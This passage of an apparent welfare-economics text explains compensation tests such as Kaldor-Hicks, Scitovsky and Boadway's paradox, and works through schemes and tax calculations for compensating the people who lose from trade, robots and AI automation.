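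The rules the axioms allow can also be strange. Under one such rule for four people and three options, three people can override one. Suppose two people rank the options x-y-z, one ranks them z-x-y and one ranks them y-z-x. The rule then places x above y and y above z, each by three votes to one. But people split two against two on x and z, so those options stay unranked and strict preference is not transitive. With seven people and three options, the axioms also permit a rule under which five people can override two but six cannot override one. Adding the condition that extra support never hurts an option would exclude that rule.

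A more serious objection is that these rules count people and ignore how much each person gains or loses. Rothbard gives the example of a change that enslaves 1 percent of the population to benefit the other 99 percent. A rule of this type could approve that change if there were only three options. The rule avoids comparing gains with losses, but it also gives up the protection that made the Pareto filter attractive.

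### A way out of Arrow's theorem, or a new name for indecision

Formally, Sen's rule does escape Arrow's theorem. It has no dictator, treats people alike and always provides at least one best option. In *Aggregating Rankings of Coalitions to Rank Individuals*, Suzuki (2026) calls it a classical escape route and builds a similar rule for ranking individuals, such as researchers, by how well their teams perform on several measures. As in Arrow's setting, the approach is useful there because stricter ways of combining the measures lead to contradictions.

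Gibbard was less impressed, and called the remaining dilemma "as embarrassing as Arrow's". A group whose members can each prevent a decision replaces the one person who decides everything. Relaxing the requirements further doesn't remove the problem. Blair and Pollak (1982) required only that strict preferences not run in circles. They found that when there are more options than people, somebody can still veto a certain number of pairs, and that the share of pairs some individual can veto approaches 100 percent as the number of options grows without limit.

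More information about people's lives helps only a little in this framework. *Non-dictatorial extensive social choice* (Kamaga 2007) lets each person also judge how well off others would be, for instance whether it is better to be Ana under s or Cleo under q. Kevin Roberts had shown in 1980 that if the social ranking has to be complete and transitive, a dictator emerges even with these judgments. Kamaga weakened transitivity to quasi-transitivity and found a new anonymous rule that uses them, but slightly stronger conditions eliminate it and leave only Sen's. This result is about reconciling many people's conflicting judgments, so it does not show that a single agreed comparison of gains and losses would be useless.

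There is a strong case that Sen's rule only relabels indecision, because the group still has to choose among all the Pareto optimal options, and the rule gives no reason for choosing one over another. The small improvement argument is also an objection to calling unranked options tied, since s would still tie with q if Ana and Ben had 900 each instead of 9.

Calling unranked options equally good can also do harm. In their revised version, Bossert and Suzumura (2007) note that the Pareto extension rule can be inconsistent, and that consistency protects someone from becoming a "money pump". Suppose a group at r accepts s, which it counts as equally good, and then q, which it counts as equal to s. Ana would gain from a return to r, so she gives up a little of that gain to bring it about. The group is then back where it started, except that Ana is slightly worse off. A group that leaves these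 pairs unranked has no such reason to swap. But if it faces one pair at a time and treats every unranked swap as permissible, it can also move from r through s to q. Keeping r among the options prevents this, because q is not maximal while r is available.

Leaving pairs unranked also helps anyone who wants to rank them later. Suzumura proved that a ranking can be extended to a complete and transitive one, without reversing or weakening any of its judgments, if and only if it is consistent. The plain Pareto rule is always consistent, but Sen's rule often isn't. For example, a ranking by total wellbeing keeps r and t above q and ranks the other four pairs, with s at the top. Someone who had left those pairs unranked could adopt this ranking without taking anything back, but someone who had called s and q equally good could not.

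## Asking whether winners could compensate losers

Neither Sen's rule nor Weymark's gives Ana, Ben and Cleo a reason to move from q to s. In 1939 the economists Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks proposed a test that might supply one without comparing different people's satisfaction. A change passes if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off. The compensation is hypothetical, so a change can pass even if the losers receive nothing.

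### The repeal of the Corn Laws

The Corn Laws restricted grain imports into Britain, which kept bread expensive and farmland profitable. When Parliament repealed them in 1846, people who bought bread gained and landowners lost, so the repeal was not a Pareto improvement. According to *Welfare Economics*, an encyclopedia article on the field, Roy Harrod argued in 1938 that the community's gain exceeds the landlords' loss only if we treat the people affected as equal in some sense. Robbins traced this assumption to ethics.

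Kaldor replied in a short note that economists could do without it. *Kaldor-Hicks compensation*, in The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, recounts that he thought an economist who recommends a reform need only show that the rest of the community could fully compensate everyone who suffers and still be better off. Whether to pay the landlords was, in his view, "a political question" on which economists had no special authority.

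Hicks (1939), in *The Foundations of Welfare Economics*, argued that any ordinary change in economic policy alters prices, which helps people on one side of a market and hurts those on the other. No simple reform could therefore meet the condition that nobody loses. Adding up people's satisfactions would not solve the problem, because it would be like taking a temperature with many thermometers that work on different principles. An economist would have to weight the readings, and equal weights are only one choice among many. Kaldor's test seemed to avoid this weighting.

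Hicks was less comfortable than Kaldor with leaving the losers uncompensated. He wrote that past reforms had seldom come with compensation, so economic progress had accumulated "a roll of victims" long enough to give sound policy a bad name. He wanted economists to consider every reform together with some way to compensate the losers, though he found no general principle for deciding when they should actually receive compensation.

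A change from x to y passes *Kaldor's test* if transfers made after the change could leave everyone at least as well off as in x and someone better off. Hicks used this test in 1939, but economists now attach his name to a different one, described in *The Erroneous Foundations of Law and Economics* (Glick and Lozada, 2021). A change fails *Hicks's test* if the losers could bribe the winners beforehand to give it up and still be better off than if it went ahead. Repealing the Corn Laws, for example, passes Kaldor's test if bread buyers could make up the landlords' lost income after repeal and still gain. It fails Hicks's test if the landlords could have paid bread buyers enough to make them content with expensive bread and still have done better than under repeal.

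Lozada (2021) proves that a move from x to y passes Hicks's test exactly when the move back from y to x fails Kaldor's.

We cannot apply either test to q = (4, 4, 4) and s = (9, 9, 3) from those numbers alone. Ana and Ben can give Cleo goods or money, not units of wellbeing, so we would have to know what they have under s and how much of it Cleo would want in return for her loss.

Kaldor's test also ignores how people actually share the goods after a change. Suppose Ana cares almost entirely about bread and has 30 loaves, while Ben cares almost entirely about wine and has 30 bottles. A reform raises output to 31 of each, but Ana ends up with the wine and Ben with the bread. Both are worse off, yet the reform passes because swapping the goods would leave both better off than before. Lozada shows that any change that increases the supply of some goods and reduces none passes, whoever gets them.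 Many economists use versions of the test that exclude such cases by requiring at least one actual winner.

### Two states, each better than the other

Tibor Scitovsky found a more serious problem in 1941. Take two people, Ana and Ben, and two states of their economy, with different quantities of goods in each:

| State | Actual levels (Ana, Ben) | Levels after a possible redistribution |
|---|---|---|
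| A | (10, 4) | (6, 10) |
| B | (5, 9) | (11, 5) |

Suppose Ana and Ben are in A and consider moving to B. Ana would fall from 10 to 5 and Ben would rise from 4 to 9. But Ben could then give Ana some of his goods, producing (11, 5), which both prefer to A, so the move passes Kaldor's test.

Suppose they have moved to B without any payment. Going back would make Ana better off and Ben worse off, but Ana could then give Ben some of her goods, producing (6, 10), which both prefer to B. The move back therefore also passes the test, and each state counts as better than the other, which Scitovsky called an "absurd result". Under Hicks's test, both moves fail, because whoever would lose from a move always has enough to bribe the other person not to make it.

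Economists usually explain this with the *utility possibility frontier*. A state's frontier is the set of the best combinations of levels that people could reach by redistributing that state's goods. If we plot Ana's level horizontally and Ben's vertically, A's frontier runs through (6, 10) and (10, 4), and B's through (5, 9) and (11, 5). If both are straight lines, they cross at (8, 7). B's goods can do more for the pair when Ana has the larger share, as she does in A, so B looks better from A. A's goods can do more when Ben has the larger share, as he does in B, so A looks better from B.

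The frontiers would cross whatever units we used for Ana's and Ben's levels of satisfaction, so the contradiction arises even if we never compare her satisfaction with his.

*Welfare Economics* likens the reversal to a familiar problem with price indices. Kaldor's test resembles comparing the value of two batches of goods at the initial prices. But prices depend partly on who has the money, because richer people's tastes influence them more. At the prices that prevail after the move, the other batch may be worth more.

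How often reversals happen is less clear. Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, cite a result that they arise only with inferior goods, which people buy less of as they get richer, unless the economy's production possibilities cross. Crossing means that the economy can make more of some goods than before but less of others. New technology seldom has that effect, but changes in the law easily can, so legal changes may cause reversals more often. For instance, a rule that allows more pollution may let one industry produce more and force another to produce less.

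### Three repairs

Scitovsky's own remedy was a double test, under which a move counts as an improvement only if it passes Kaldor's test and the move back fails it. This removes the contradiction between A and B, since neither now counts as better than the other, but it again leaves some choices unranked, which Kaldor's test was meant to avoid.

It also allows contradictions among more than two states. W. M. Gorman proved in 1955 that the double test can be intransitive. A circle of four states is enough to show how:

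| State | Actual levels (Ana, Ben) | Levels that transfers can reach |
|---|---|---|
| J | (3, 15) | Ana + 2 × Ben = 33 |
| K | (5, 20) | 2 × Ana + Ben = 30 |
| L | (15, 3) | 2 × Ana + Ben = 33 |
| M | (20, 5) | Ana + 2 × Ben = 30 |

K is better than J because both people gain, and no transfer in J could match K. L is better than K because transfers in L could produce (6, 21), while no transfer in K could produce (15, 3). M is better than L because both people gain, and no transfer in L could match M. J is better than M because transfers in J could produce (21, 6), while no transfer in M could produce (3, 15). A group that follows the double test could therefore cycle through these four states forever, even though two of the four steps are actual Pareto improvements.

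Paul Samuelson argued in 1950 that Scitovsky should have compared everything possible in one state with everything possible in the other. By this standard, y is better than x only if y's whole frontier lies outside x's. The standard is transitive, because if one frontier lies outside a second, and the second lies outside a third, then the first also lies outside the third. But when two frontiers cross, the standard ranks neither state above the other.

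Samuelson's standard gives odd results in the four-state example. The frontiers of J and K cross, so K doesn't count as better than J, even though both people are better off in K. The frontier of L lies entirely outside that of K, so L does count as better than K, although Ben falls from 20 to 3 without compensation. A larger frontier means that people could be better off, but it is weak evidence of how they will actually fare. Samuelson also showed that a rise in national income, measured at the new prices, does not prove that the frontier has moved outward.

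In 1946, A. Radomysler warned that applying the compensation tests repeatedly might reduce the purchasing power of the poor. Ian Little shared this concern and argued in 1950 that a change should both pass a compensation test and lead to a satisfactory distribution of welfare. Under this dual criterion, someone considering the move from K to L would have to decide whether it is acceptable for Ana to have so much more and Ben so much less. The criterion is more sensible than its predecessors, but it requires value judgments, which the compensation test was invented to avoid.

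Sen raised an objection that none of these repairs answers. DeMartino quotes him in *Harming Irreparably*: "Even if the gainers could overcompensate the losers, why is that an improvement?" If the winners pay in full, the Pareto comparison is enough to approve the change, and if they don't, the fact that they could have paid doesn't make Ben any better off. Graaff (1989) concludes in *Kaldor on Welfare* that Kaldor's test is best regarded as a test of economic efficiency. That is a reasonable reading, but it makes passing the test at most one point in favor of a change.

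### Adding up what people would pay

In practice, economists cannot draw the frontiers, so they estimate sums of money. A person's *compensating variation* for a change is the payment, made or received after the change, that would return them to their old level of satisfaction. It is the most a winner would pay to have the change, or the least a loser would accept to put up with it, counted as negative. If the sum over everyone is positive, it seems that the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off.

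In 1974 Robin Boadway showed that this inference is wrong. Consider an economy with 30 loaves of bread and 30 bottles of wine, in which Ana always spends two-thirds of her income on bread and Ben two-thirds of his on wine. A bottle costs $1 throughout. At first each has an income of $30, and a loaf also costs $1. Then a change in the law leaves Ana with $60 and Ben with $15, and Ana's extra spending raises the price of a loaf to $1.50. The economy has the same goods as before, and both ways of sharing them are Pareto optimal.

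| Move | Ana | Ben | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| To the new state | +$20.69 | −$19.34 | +$1.35 |
| Back to the old state | −$15.79 | +$16.90 | +$1.11 |

The sum is positive in both directions, so both the change and its reversal appear to be improvements. But neither passes Kaldor's test, because no redistribution of 30 loaves and 30 bottles could make Ana and Ben both better off than they were in either state.

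The reason becomes clear if we write the sum as a difference:

sum = cost of all the goods at the new prices − least cost, at those prices, of giving everyone their old satisfaction.

After the move to the new state, all the goods together cost $75, and so would Ana's and Ben's old bundles, which together contained the same goods. But bread has become more expensive relative to wine, so each of them could reach their old satisfaction for less money by buying less bread and more wine. That would cost $73.65 in total, leaving $1.35. On the move back, bread becomes cheaper relative to wine, and they could save by buying more bread and less wine. The surplus is only hypothetical, because if Ana actually paid Ben, the price of bread would change again.

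Charles Blackorby and David Donaldson found in 1990 that such cases are typical. When a society moves between efficient states, the sum of compensating variations is never negative, and it is positive whenever relative prices change and people substitute one good for another. According to The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics and the Law, the sum is less consistent than Kaldor's test, because it can give contradictory results even when Kaldor's test does not. The contradiction disappears if there is only one good, relative prices stay the same, people do not substitute between goods, or everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending in the same proportions at every income.

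Zerbe and Scott cite a result by Boadway and Neil Bruce that a change can pass Kaldor's test only if its compensating variations add up to more than zero. A negative sum therefore rules out full compensation, but a positive sum does not prove that it is possible.

An alternative measure, the *equivalent variation*, is the payment that would leave a person as well off as the change would, if made instead of it. For a winner, it is the least they would accept to give the change up, and for a loser, the most they would pay to stop it. If these amounts add up to more than zero, giving everyone their new satisfaction would cost more, at the old prices, than all the old goods are worth. No redistribution of the old goods could then match the new state, so the change passes Hicks's test. A positive sum doesn't show that the change passes Kaldor's test, and some changes pass Hicks's test without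 one. When the compensating variations have a positive sum and the equivalent variations do not, the two sums don't show whether the change passes either test.

### Coming out ahead over many projects

DeMartino criticizes the test, but he thinks it has a better defense than the appeal to hypothetical payments. Different policies hurt different people, so if a government keeps choosing policies whose benefits exceed their costs, almost everyone may gain from the whole series. The people who lose from one policy would then be compensated, in effect, by their gains from the others.

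The economist Deirdre McCloskey defends innovation while granting that Swedish timber put English woodmen out of work and that cars did the same to American blacksmiths. She asks which of two societies people would rather be born into. The first forbids every innovation that causes anybody a loss, and its income stays at $3 a day. The second allows innovation and reaches $137 a day. This is a strong argument against requiring every new technology to be a Pareto improvement, but a weaker one for leaving losers uncompensated, because a society could allow innovation and also pay some of the people it hurts. McCloskey suggests that the second society might have a safety net like Norway's.

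Zerbe and Scott tested the long-run defense with computer simulations. In each run, a government carried out up to 100 projects, each with benefits greater than its costs. A lottery decided who received the benefits, while everyone shared the costs roughly as Americans in different tax brackets share the income tax. After about 20 projects, around 90 percent of people had received more than they had paid, and further projects hardly raised this share. The top tenth of earners paid about 70 percent of the costs but had no better chance in the lottery, so many of them paid more than they received. When everyone paid the same amount, most runs left every person with a net gain.

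The result held despite quite large mistakes in choosing projects. When each project had a 40 percent chance of costing more than it was worth, an average of 78 percent of people were still better off overall.

The result was more sensitive to whether past winners were more likely to win again. In another set of runs, benefiting from one project raised a person's weight in the next lottery by a fixed percentage, and missing out lowered it by the same percentage. When the percentage was below 10, at least nine people in ten came out ahead in 91 percent of the runs. When it could be anything below 30, this happened in only 60 percent of the runs. At 30 percent, someone who wins three times in a row has more than six times the weight of someone who loses three times in a row.

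Zerbe and Scott admit that benefits do not fall at random in practice, since some groups have more political influence than others. They also describe a possible downward spiral, which independent lotteries cannot produce. If poorer people bear significant losses from one project, they can offer less for the next, so later projects are less likely to favor them.

A larger limitation is that the worst a project can do to anyone in these simulations is tax them, whereas the woodmen and blacksmiths lost their livelihoods. DeMartino points out that the long-run defense needs each loss to be small compared with a person's later gains, and A. Mitchell Polinsky, who set out a version of it in 1972, explicitly assumed that no loss or series of losses would bankrupt anyone. The defense also assumes that money can make up for every loss, which is doubtful when a policy destroys a community or shortens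 lives. The simulations therefore give the defense good support when it is applied to tax-funded parks and minor roads, but little support when it is applied to sudden changes in trade or technology.

Even a long series of changes that pass the Kaldor-Hicks test may help no one. By Chapman's account, each of his three contracts passes the test, yet together they leave A, B and C all worse off than at the start.

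### Cost-benefit analysis and the weight of money

The test is still used despite these problems. In cost-benefit analysis, officials estimate what a project's winners would pay for it and subtract what its losers would accept as compensation. They usually count a pure transfer of money as zero, because one person's gain equals another's loss. The case for free trade relies on similar reasoning. Glick and Lozada report that in a 2012 survey of prominent academic economists, nobody disagreed that free trade improves efficiency and that its long-run gains exceed any losses.

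The usual justification for ignoring Boadway's paradox is that most projects are too small to change relative prices much. This is plausible for a footbridge, but much less so for Kaldor's original example, the repeal of the Corn Laws, because repeal was meant to make grain cheaper relative to other goods. The repeal is therefore among the cases in which summing people's gains and losses in money is least reliable.

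Willingness to pay also depends on wealth. Suppose an extra dollar adds 1 unit to Ana's wellbeing and 10 to Cleo's, because Cleo is poor. Ana would pay $300 for a new flight route, and Cleo would accept $200 to live with the noise. The route passes the compensation test by $100, even though Ana gains 300 units of wellbeing and Cleo loses 2,000. By counting every dollar equally, the test gives each unit of Ana's wellbeing ten times the weight of Cleo's. If Ana actually paid Cleo $250, both would be better off, so the problem comes from leaving the compensation hypothetical.

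In a starker example from Lozada, a thief takes an object from someone who would have sold it for a certain price. If the thief is rich enough that he would gladly have paid that price, the theft passes Kaldor's test, leaving aside its effects on other people's behavior. If the thief wants the object just as much but could not afford it, the same theft fails. Hicks's test can disadvantage poor people in another way, because it depends on what the losers could pay to prevent a change, and people with little money cannot offer much however badly the change would hurt them.

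Friedman, in *The Need for Interpersonal Utility in Economics*, compares the test with the economist Alfred Marshall's older approach. Marshall also measured gains and losses by what people would pay, but he openly treated money as an imperfect substitute for satisfaction. He expected differences in how much a dollar matters to each person to average out when a change affected many people. Friedman argues that Kaldor and Hicks must make the same comparison between people to show that a change is good, but that their test makes this less obvious. Marshall's assumption may be reasonable when the winners and losers are about equally rich, but it fails for policies that consistently benefit one income group at another's expense.

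Ellerman (2014), in *On a fallacy in the Kaldor-Hicks efficiency-equity analysis*, questions treating payments as mere redistribution. Mary values her apple at 50 cents and John values it at a dollar, so she sells it to him for 75 cents. Measured in money, moving the apple creates 50 cents of value and moving the 75 cents creates none. Measured in apples, the payment creates three-quarters of an apple of value, because the 75 cents is worth three-quarters of an apple to John and one and a half apples to Mary, while moving the apple creates none. The sale as a whole benefits both people in either unit, but the choice of unit determines which half an economist would recommend as efficient and which half they would leave to politicians.

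Analysts would reduce some of these problems if they gave more weight to a dollar that goes to a poor person. But they would then have to decide how much more a dollar matters to a poor person than to a rich one, which is the comparison Kaldor had hoped to avoid.

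## Paying the losers from technological change

If Ana and Ben move from q to s and pay Cleo enough to cover her loss, the move and the payment together can be a Pareto improvement, but the move alone cannot. On this view, anyone who says that a new technology benefits everybody has to be describing the technology together with payments that are actually made.

Actually paying the losers answers Sen's objection to compensation tests, but it raises practical problems that hypothetical payment avoids. Somebody has to identify the losers, estimate their losses, and raise the money without making other people worse off.

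### When everyone gains and when everyone could

Korinek and Stiglitz (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, asked when a technology that replaces workers can leave everybody better off. They began with an ideal economy in which people can insure themselves against any event before they know whether they will be workers or innovators. People would want insurance against a machine that makes their skills worthless. Those who became innovators would then owe money to those who became workers, so everyone would gain from new technology without government help.

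Workers cannot buy insurance against technological change. They would have had to buy it before anyone had a clear idea of artificial intelligence, because once the danger is plausible the premium is already high, and a contract about something nobody has invented is hard to write. The natural sellers are the future winners, who know more about the technology than the workers do and would have little reason to innovate if they had signed away all their returns. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that taxing winners to pay losers does roughly what a complete insurance market would have done, and so should not count as interference with an efficient market. A winner could correctly object that they never signed anything, since the argument rests on a hypothetical contract. But unlike Kaldor's test, the argument gives a reason to actually pay the losers.

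Now suppose there is no insurance but the government can move money between people at no cost. If markets otherwise work well, a technology that raises output pushes the utility possibility frontier outward, and the larger output can be divided so that both workers and innovators are better off. Whether both groups actually gain depends on what the government does. Korinek and Stiglitz regard Luddism, the movement against textile machinery in England around 1800, as a rational response from workers who lose from new technology and receive too little compensation.

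Transferring money usually has a cost, since taxes can lead people to work or invest less. Suppose innovators gain 5 and workers lose 2. If every unit that reaches the workers costs the innovators 3, full compensation costs 6 and leaves the innovators worse off than under the old technology. No Pareto improvement is then available, although the technology raised total output before any transfer.

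Even if transfers cost nothing to make, they may not be enough to compensate the losers when markets work badly. Korinek and Stiglitz give the example of improvements in farming around 1900. Crop prices collapsed, and farmers who needed to move to the cities could not borrow the money to move. They also stopped buying manufactured goods, which hurt workers in the cities. The better technology therefore moved the frontier inward.

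### Innovators' profits and other people's wages

A new technology changes the distribution of income in two ways. First, innovators earn a surplus, and because patents or scarce skills keep competitors out, it often exceeds what the innovation cost them. Korinek and Stiglitz think governments can tax much of this excess without discouraging innovation. They doubt that Bill Gates would have behaved very differently had he known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion. Stronger competition policy and shorter patents would also spread the surplus by lowering prices sooner, but people with the most to spend gain the most from lower prices.

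Second, the technology changes wages and the prices of other things used in production, such as land and equipment. Korinek and Stiglitz model machines that do exactly what human workers do. Take an economy with 100 workers and 100 units of other capital, such as buildings, where output is the square root of capital times labor and each of the two receives half. Then add machines that do the work of 44 people:

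| Income of | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 41.7 |
| Owners of other capital | 50 | 60 |
| Owners of the machines | 0 | 18.3 |
| Total | 100 | 120 |

Workers lose 8.3 because labor has become less scarce, and the owners of other capital gain 10 because capital has become scarcer relative to labor. Korinek and Stiglitz prove that for each small addition of machines, the gain to other capital exactly equals the loss to existing labor. The reason is that an extra machine earns just what it adds to output, which leaves the total for everybody else unchanged. (Over the whole change, capital gains 1.7 more than workers lose, because the first machines also earn less as later ones arrive.)

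The owners of the buildings did nothing to earn this windfall. A tax of 8.3 on them would restore the workers' income and still leave the owners 1.7 ahead, and since the buildings already exist, the tax can't discourage anyone from putting them up. But the government must be able to tell old capital from new, because the same tax on new buildings would reduce investment. Over a longer period people build more capital, and wages may recover. But if production depends on something nobody can make more of, such as land, real wages fall and the landowners collect the gains. The case for a tax is strongest here, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it.

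### Finding one hundred losers among three hundred claimants

A government that wants nobody to lose has to consider each person's losses, because "workers" is far too broad a category. Suppose that each year a technology costs 100 workers $20,000 each and brings other people total gains of $3 million. Paying each worker exactly what they lost would cost $2 million a year and leave $1 million of the gains.

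Suppose another 200 people held similar jobs and left them in the same year, but would have left anyway. If officials cannot tell the two groups apart on paper, they have to pay all 300 people. That would cost $6 million, twice the total gain, so the money would run out after 150 claimants. Sharing the $3 million equally would give each claimant $10,000 and leave every real loser $10,000 short.

Uneven losses make compensation difficult even when every claim is honest. If the 100 workers each lose between $10,000 and $30,000 and officials know only that range, they have to pay every worker $30,000 to be sure that nobody loses, which uses up the winners' entire gain. Charging the winners a flat amount can also make some of them losers. If 1,000 winners gain $3,000 on average and each pays $2,000, anyone who gained less than $2,000 ends up worse off.

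Asking people what they lost doesn't solve this because, as Rothbard argued, those who can collect money by reporting a loss will report one. Hammond and Sempere (1995), in *Limits to the Potential Gains from Economic Integration*, raise the same objection to the classical proofs that more efficient production can benefit everyone. The proofs rely on *lump-sum transfers*, which are payments or taxes that people cannot alter by changing their behavior. The second welfare theorem, a standard result about reaching a chosen distribution through markets, relies on them too. To set such transfers correctly, a government needs information that people have good reason to misreport.

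*Pigou Creates Losers* gives economists a test, which they can apply to data, of whether payments can make a policy a Pareto improvement. The test compares the policy's efficiency gain with how well the facts used to set the payments predict each person's burden. The worse the prediction, the larger the gain has to be. The paper concludes that no feasible set of payments would make a gasoline tax meant to correct for carbon emissions a Pareto improvement. This is plausible, since two households with the same income can drive very different distances.

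Korinek and Stiglitz accept that strict Pareto improvements are "very difficult to find" if one counts every person. For example, one innovator's success may ruin another. They recommend looking at groups large enough to matter politically or economically, with a safety net for individuals who still lose out. This is a sensible way to make policy, but it gives up the guarantee that made the Pareto comparison attractive, because a group can gain on average while some of its members lose badly.

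### Freezing what people pay and earn

In *The Gains from Free Trade*, Dixit and Norman found a way to compensate people without assessing anyone's loss. They showed that taxes on consumers can make free trade Pareto superior to restricted trade, under the same conditions that would make free trade better for a country with one consumer. As Hammond and Sempere describe it, the government freezes the prices consumers pay and their after-tax wages and dividends, but lets the prices firms face change.

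A weaver makes ten pieces of cloth a week and sells them for $10 each, earning $100. Trade opens, and imported cloth costs $6. The government taxes each imported piece $4, so customers still pay $10, and it tops up the weaver's pay to $100. Everyone can therefore buy what they bought before. If the weaver now does other work that is worth $75 to an employer, her top-up costs $25. The tax on ten imported pieces raises $40, so the government has $15 left, which it can use to cut a tax on something everybody buys.

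But she takes home $100 whether or not she changes jobs. If she stays at her loom, her work is worth only $60, the top-up costs $40, and the surplus disappears. Feenstra and Lewis (1991) argue in *Trade Adjustment Assistance and Pareto Gains From Trade* that the scheme may therefore produce no strict gains when workers and other resources have difficulty moving between industries. They propose adding a single payment for everyone willing to move.

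Suppose moving would cost the weaver the equivalent of $5 a week. A payment of $6 persuades her to go and leaves the government with $9. A second weaver, whose cost of moving is only $2, also gets $6, because officials can't tell whose costs are lower. A third, whose cost would be $12, stays at her loom on $100 and loses nothing. To choose a payment it can afford, the government needs to know how these costs are spread across the workforce, but not what they are for any one person.

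In 1962 the United States set up Trade Adjustment Assistance, which offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs because of imports. In July 2022 the Department of Labor had to stop admitting new groups of workers, though those it had already certified kept their benefits. The program lacked the other half of Feenstra and Lewis's scheme, the taxes and subsidies that freeze everybody's prices and pay, so their proof that everyone can gain did not apply to it. Eligibility also depended on why a worker had lost the job, so the problem of the 300 claimants arose again whenever imports, new machines and falling demand all affected the same factory.

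Another weakness of Dixit and Norman's scheme is that the government must tax different kinds of labor at different rates even when they earn the same. The former weaver and her new colleague both do work worth $75, but only the former weaver gets a top-up, so her colleague has an incentive to claim to have been a weaver too.

### Small taxes on robots

An ordinary income tax treats people who earn the same amount alike. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?*, Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro (2017) show why a government limited to such a tax may also want to tax robots. Suppose a machinist earns $20 an hour, or $800 in a 40-hour week, and an engineer earns $60 an hour. The government wants to help the machinist but can see only income. If it becomes more generous to people who earn $800 a week, the engineer can qualify by working just over 13 hours.

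A tax on robots raises the demand for machinists, who compete with robots, and lowers the demand for engineers, who work with them. If machinists then earn $25 an hour and engineers $50, an engineer must work 20 hours to earn what a machinist earns in a full week. Engineers are then less tempted to cut their hours, and the government can afford to give machinists more. But the tax also makes the economy produce less than it could, because firms buy too few robots.

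In a version of their model fitted to the American economy, Rebelo and his coauthors find that the best robot tax is 5.1 percent in the decade from 2018, 2.2 percent in the next decade, 0.6 percent in the one after that, and zero from then on. The tax helps routine workers who chose their occupation long ago and can no longer change it. Young people can still choose, and fewer of them would learn other skills if the government promised to be equally generous to future routine workers. The reason for the tax therefore disappears once the older workers retire. A government may find this plan hard to keep to, because in every later decade it will want to help another set of workers who can no longer change occupation.

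The tax fades because of its effects on incentives, so its fading does not show that everyone has been fully compensated. The plan is designed to give later routine workers a worse deal.

Costinot and Werning (2022), in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, reach a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about how robots and workers combine. A government that could make lump-sum transfers, or tax every good and every kind of labor separately, should use those tools to share the gains and leave robots untaxed. A government with only an income tax should tax robots to the extent that they widen wage gaps. Dizikes (2022), in *Should we tax robots?*, reports that, in the published estimates, the best tax is between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, and between 0.03 and 0.11 percent for imports. The best tax may fall as robots spread, because each additional robot then affects wages less. The estimates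 use evidence on American robots from 1990 to 2007, when one more robot per 1,000 workers lowered wages by about 0.4 percent, so they are a poor guide to the right tax on current AI.

One of Costinot and Werning's formulas comes close to a Pareto condition. They combine the robot tax with income tax changes that keep wellbeing fixed at every position in the distribution, so they never have to weigh rich against poor. But the people in those positions can change. If a machinist falls from the middle to the bottom and somebody else takes her place, the distribution stays the same and she gets no compensation.

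### Keeping workers whole as AI improves

Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, calculate how large the payments would have to be at each stage of AI's progress. They divide workers into two main groups. *Substitutable* workers, such as translators and customer service staff, do tasks that AI can do too. *Complementary* workers, such as machine learning engineers, build AI and also have productive jobs elsewhere. (A further group, which includes nurses and teachers, does neither. Their pay rises in line with output, so Jackson and Kanik leave them out of the tax calculations.)

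As long as firms use both AI and people for the same tasks, workers whom AI can replace can earn no more than the AI costs, so their pay falls as AI gets cheaper. Workers who complement AI earn more, because AI producers compete with other firms to hire them.

The simplest version of the model has two groups of equal size that matter equally to final output, and only complementary workers build AI. Let A be the productivity of AI, equal to 1 when firms begin to use it, and set both wages at 100 at that point. Then

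substitutable wage = 100 / √A, and complementary wage = 100 × √A.

A tax on complementary workers at a rate of (√A − 1) / A raises just enough to keep substitutable workers at 100. Splitting all income equally requires a rate of (A − 1) / 2A.

| A | Substitutable wage | Complementary wage | Smallest sufficient tax | Tax for equal incomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| 2.25 | 67 | 150 | 22% | 28% |
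| 4 | 50 | 200 | 25% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 33 | 300 | 22% | 44% |
| 25 | 20 | 500 | 16% | 48% |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 9% | 49.5% |

The smallest sufficient tax peaks at 25 percent, when AI is four times as productive as at the start. The rate then falls because the complementary workers' incomes grow faster than the total payment, even though the payment each substitutable worker needs rises from 50 at the peak to 90 in the last row. The tax needed to equalize incomes keeps rising because the gap between the two wages keeps widening.

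Both taxes produce Pareto improvements over the starting point. In the last row, the smaller tax leaves substitutable workers with 100 and complementary workers with 910, while the larger one leaves everyone with 505. The Pareto ordering does not rank these two results, so requiring compensation for losers does very little to determine how to share what AI adds.

In this model, the wage gap between translators and engineers during the transition depends on how productive AI is, not on how many people do each job, so retraining translators as engineers doesn't narrow it. Retraining does reduce the tax needed, since fewer people need support and more people pay for it.

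The results are encouraging partly because Jackson and Kanik assume that people work the same amount whatever the tax, so redistribution doesn't reduce output. They also assume that everyone in a group earns the same wage, so income is enough to identify the losers. If engineers worked less when taxed, or if some translators earned as much as engineers, compensating the losers would require a higher tax and might not be possible at any tax rate.

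Jackson and Kanik also consider an AI industry with a single producer. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested that taxes may have to fall on AI companies. In this version of the model, a tax on the producer's profits can eventually cover the workers' losses, but not at first, because wages start to fall as soon as firms adopt AI, while profits build up slowly. With the same equal groups as in the table, AI has to become about 5.9 times as productive as at the start before profits are sufficient. Until then, complementary workers have to contribute too. Jackson and Kanik call the result Pareto-improving for workers. It may not be a Pareto improvement for everyone, because they require only that the company's profit after tax not be negative, so a company that was already profitable could end up worse off.

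### Who gets the revenue from an automation tax

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, study a tax with a different purpose. In their model, an industry's workers are also its customers. Suppose a worker earns 100 for a task that AI can do for 30. A worker who is laid off recovers 30 percent of that income through new work or benefits, and people spend half their income on the industry's products. Each layoff costs the worker 70 and the industry 35 in sales. If there are seven equal firms, the firm that automates the task loses only 5 of those sales, and its rivals lose the other 30.

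Every firm therefore automates more than is good for the firms as a whole. A tax of 30 per automated task makes each firm pay for the sales its rivals lose when it automates. Under Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's illustrative costs of fitting AI into a business, the tax lowers the automated share of tasks from 65 to 35 percent.

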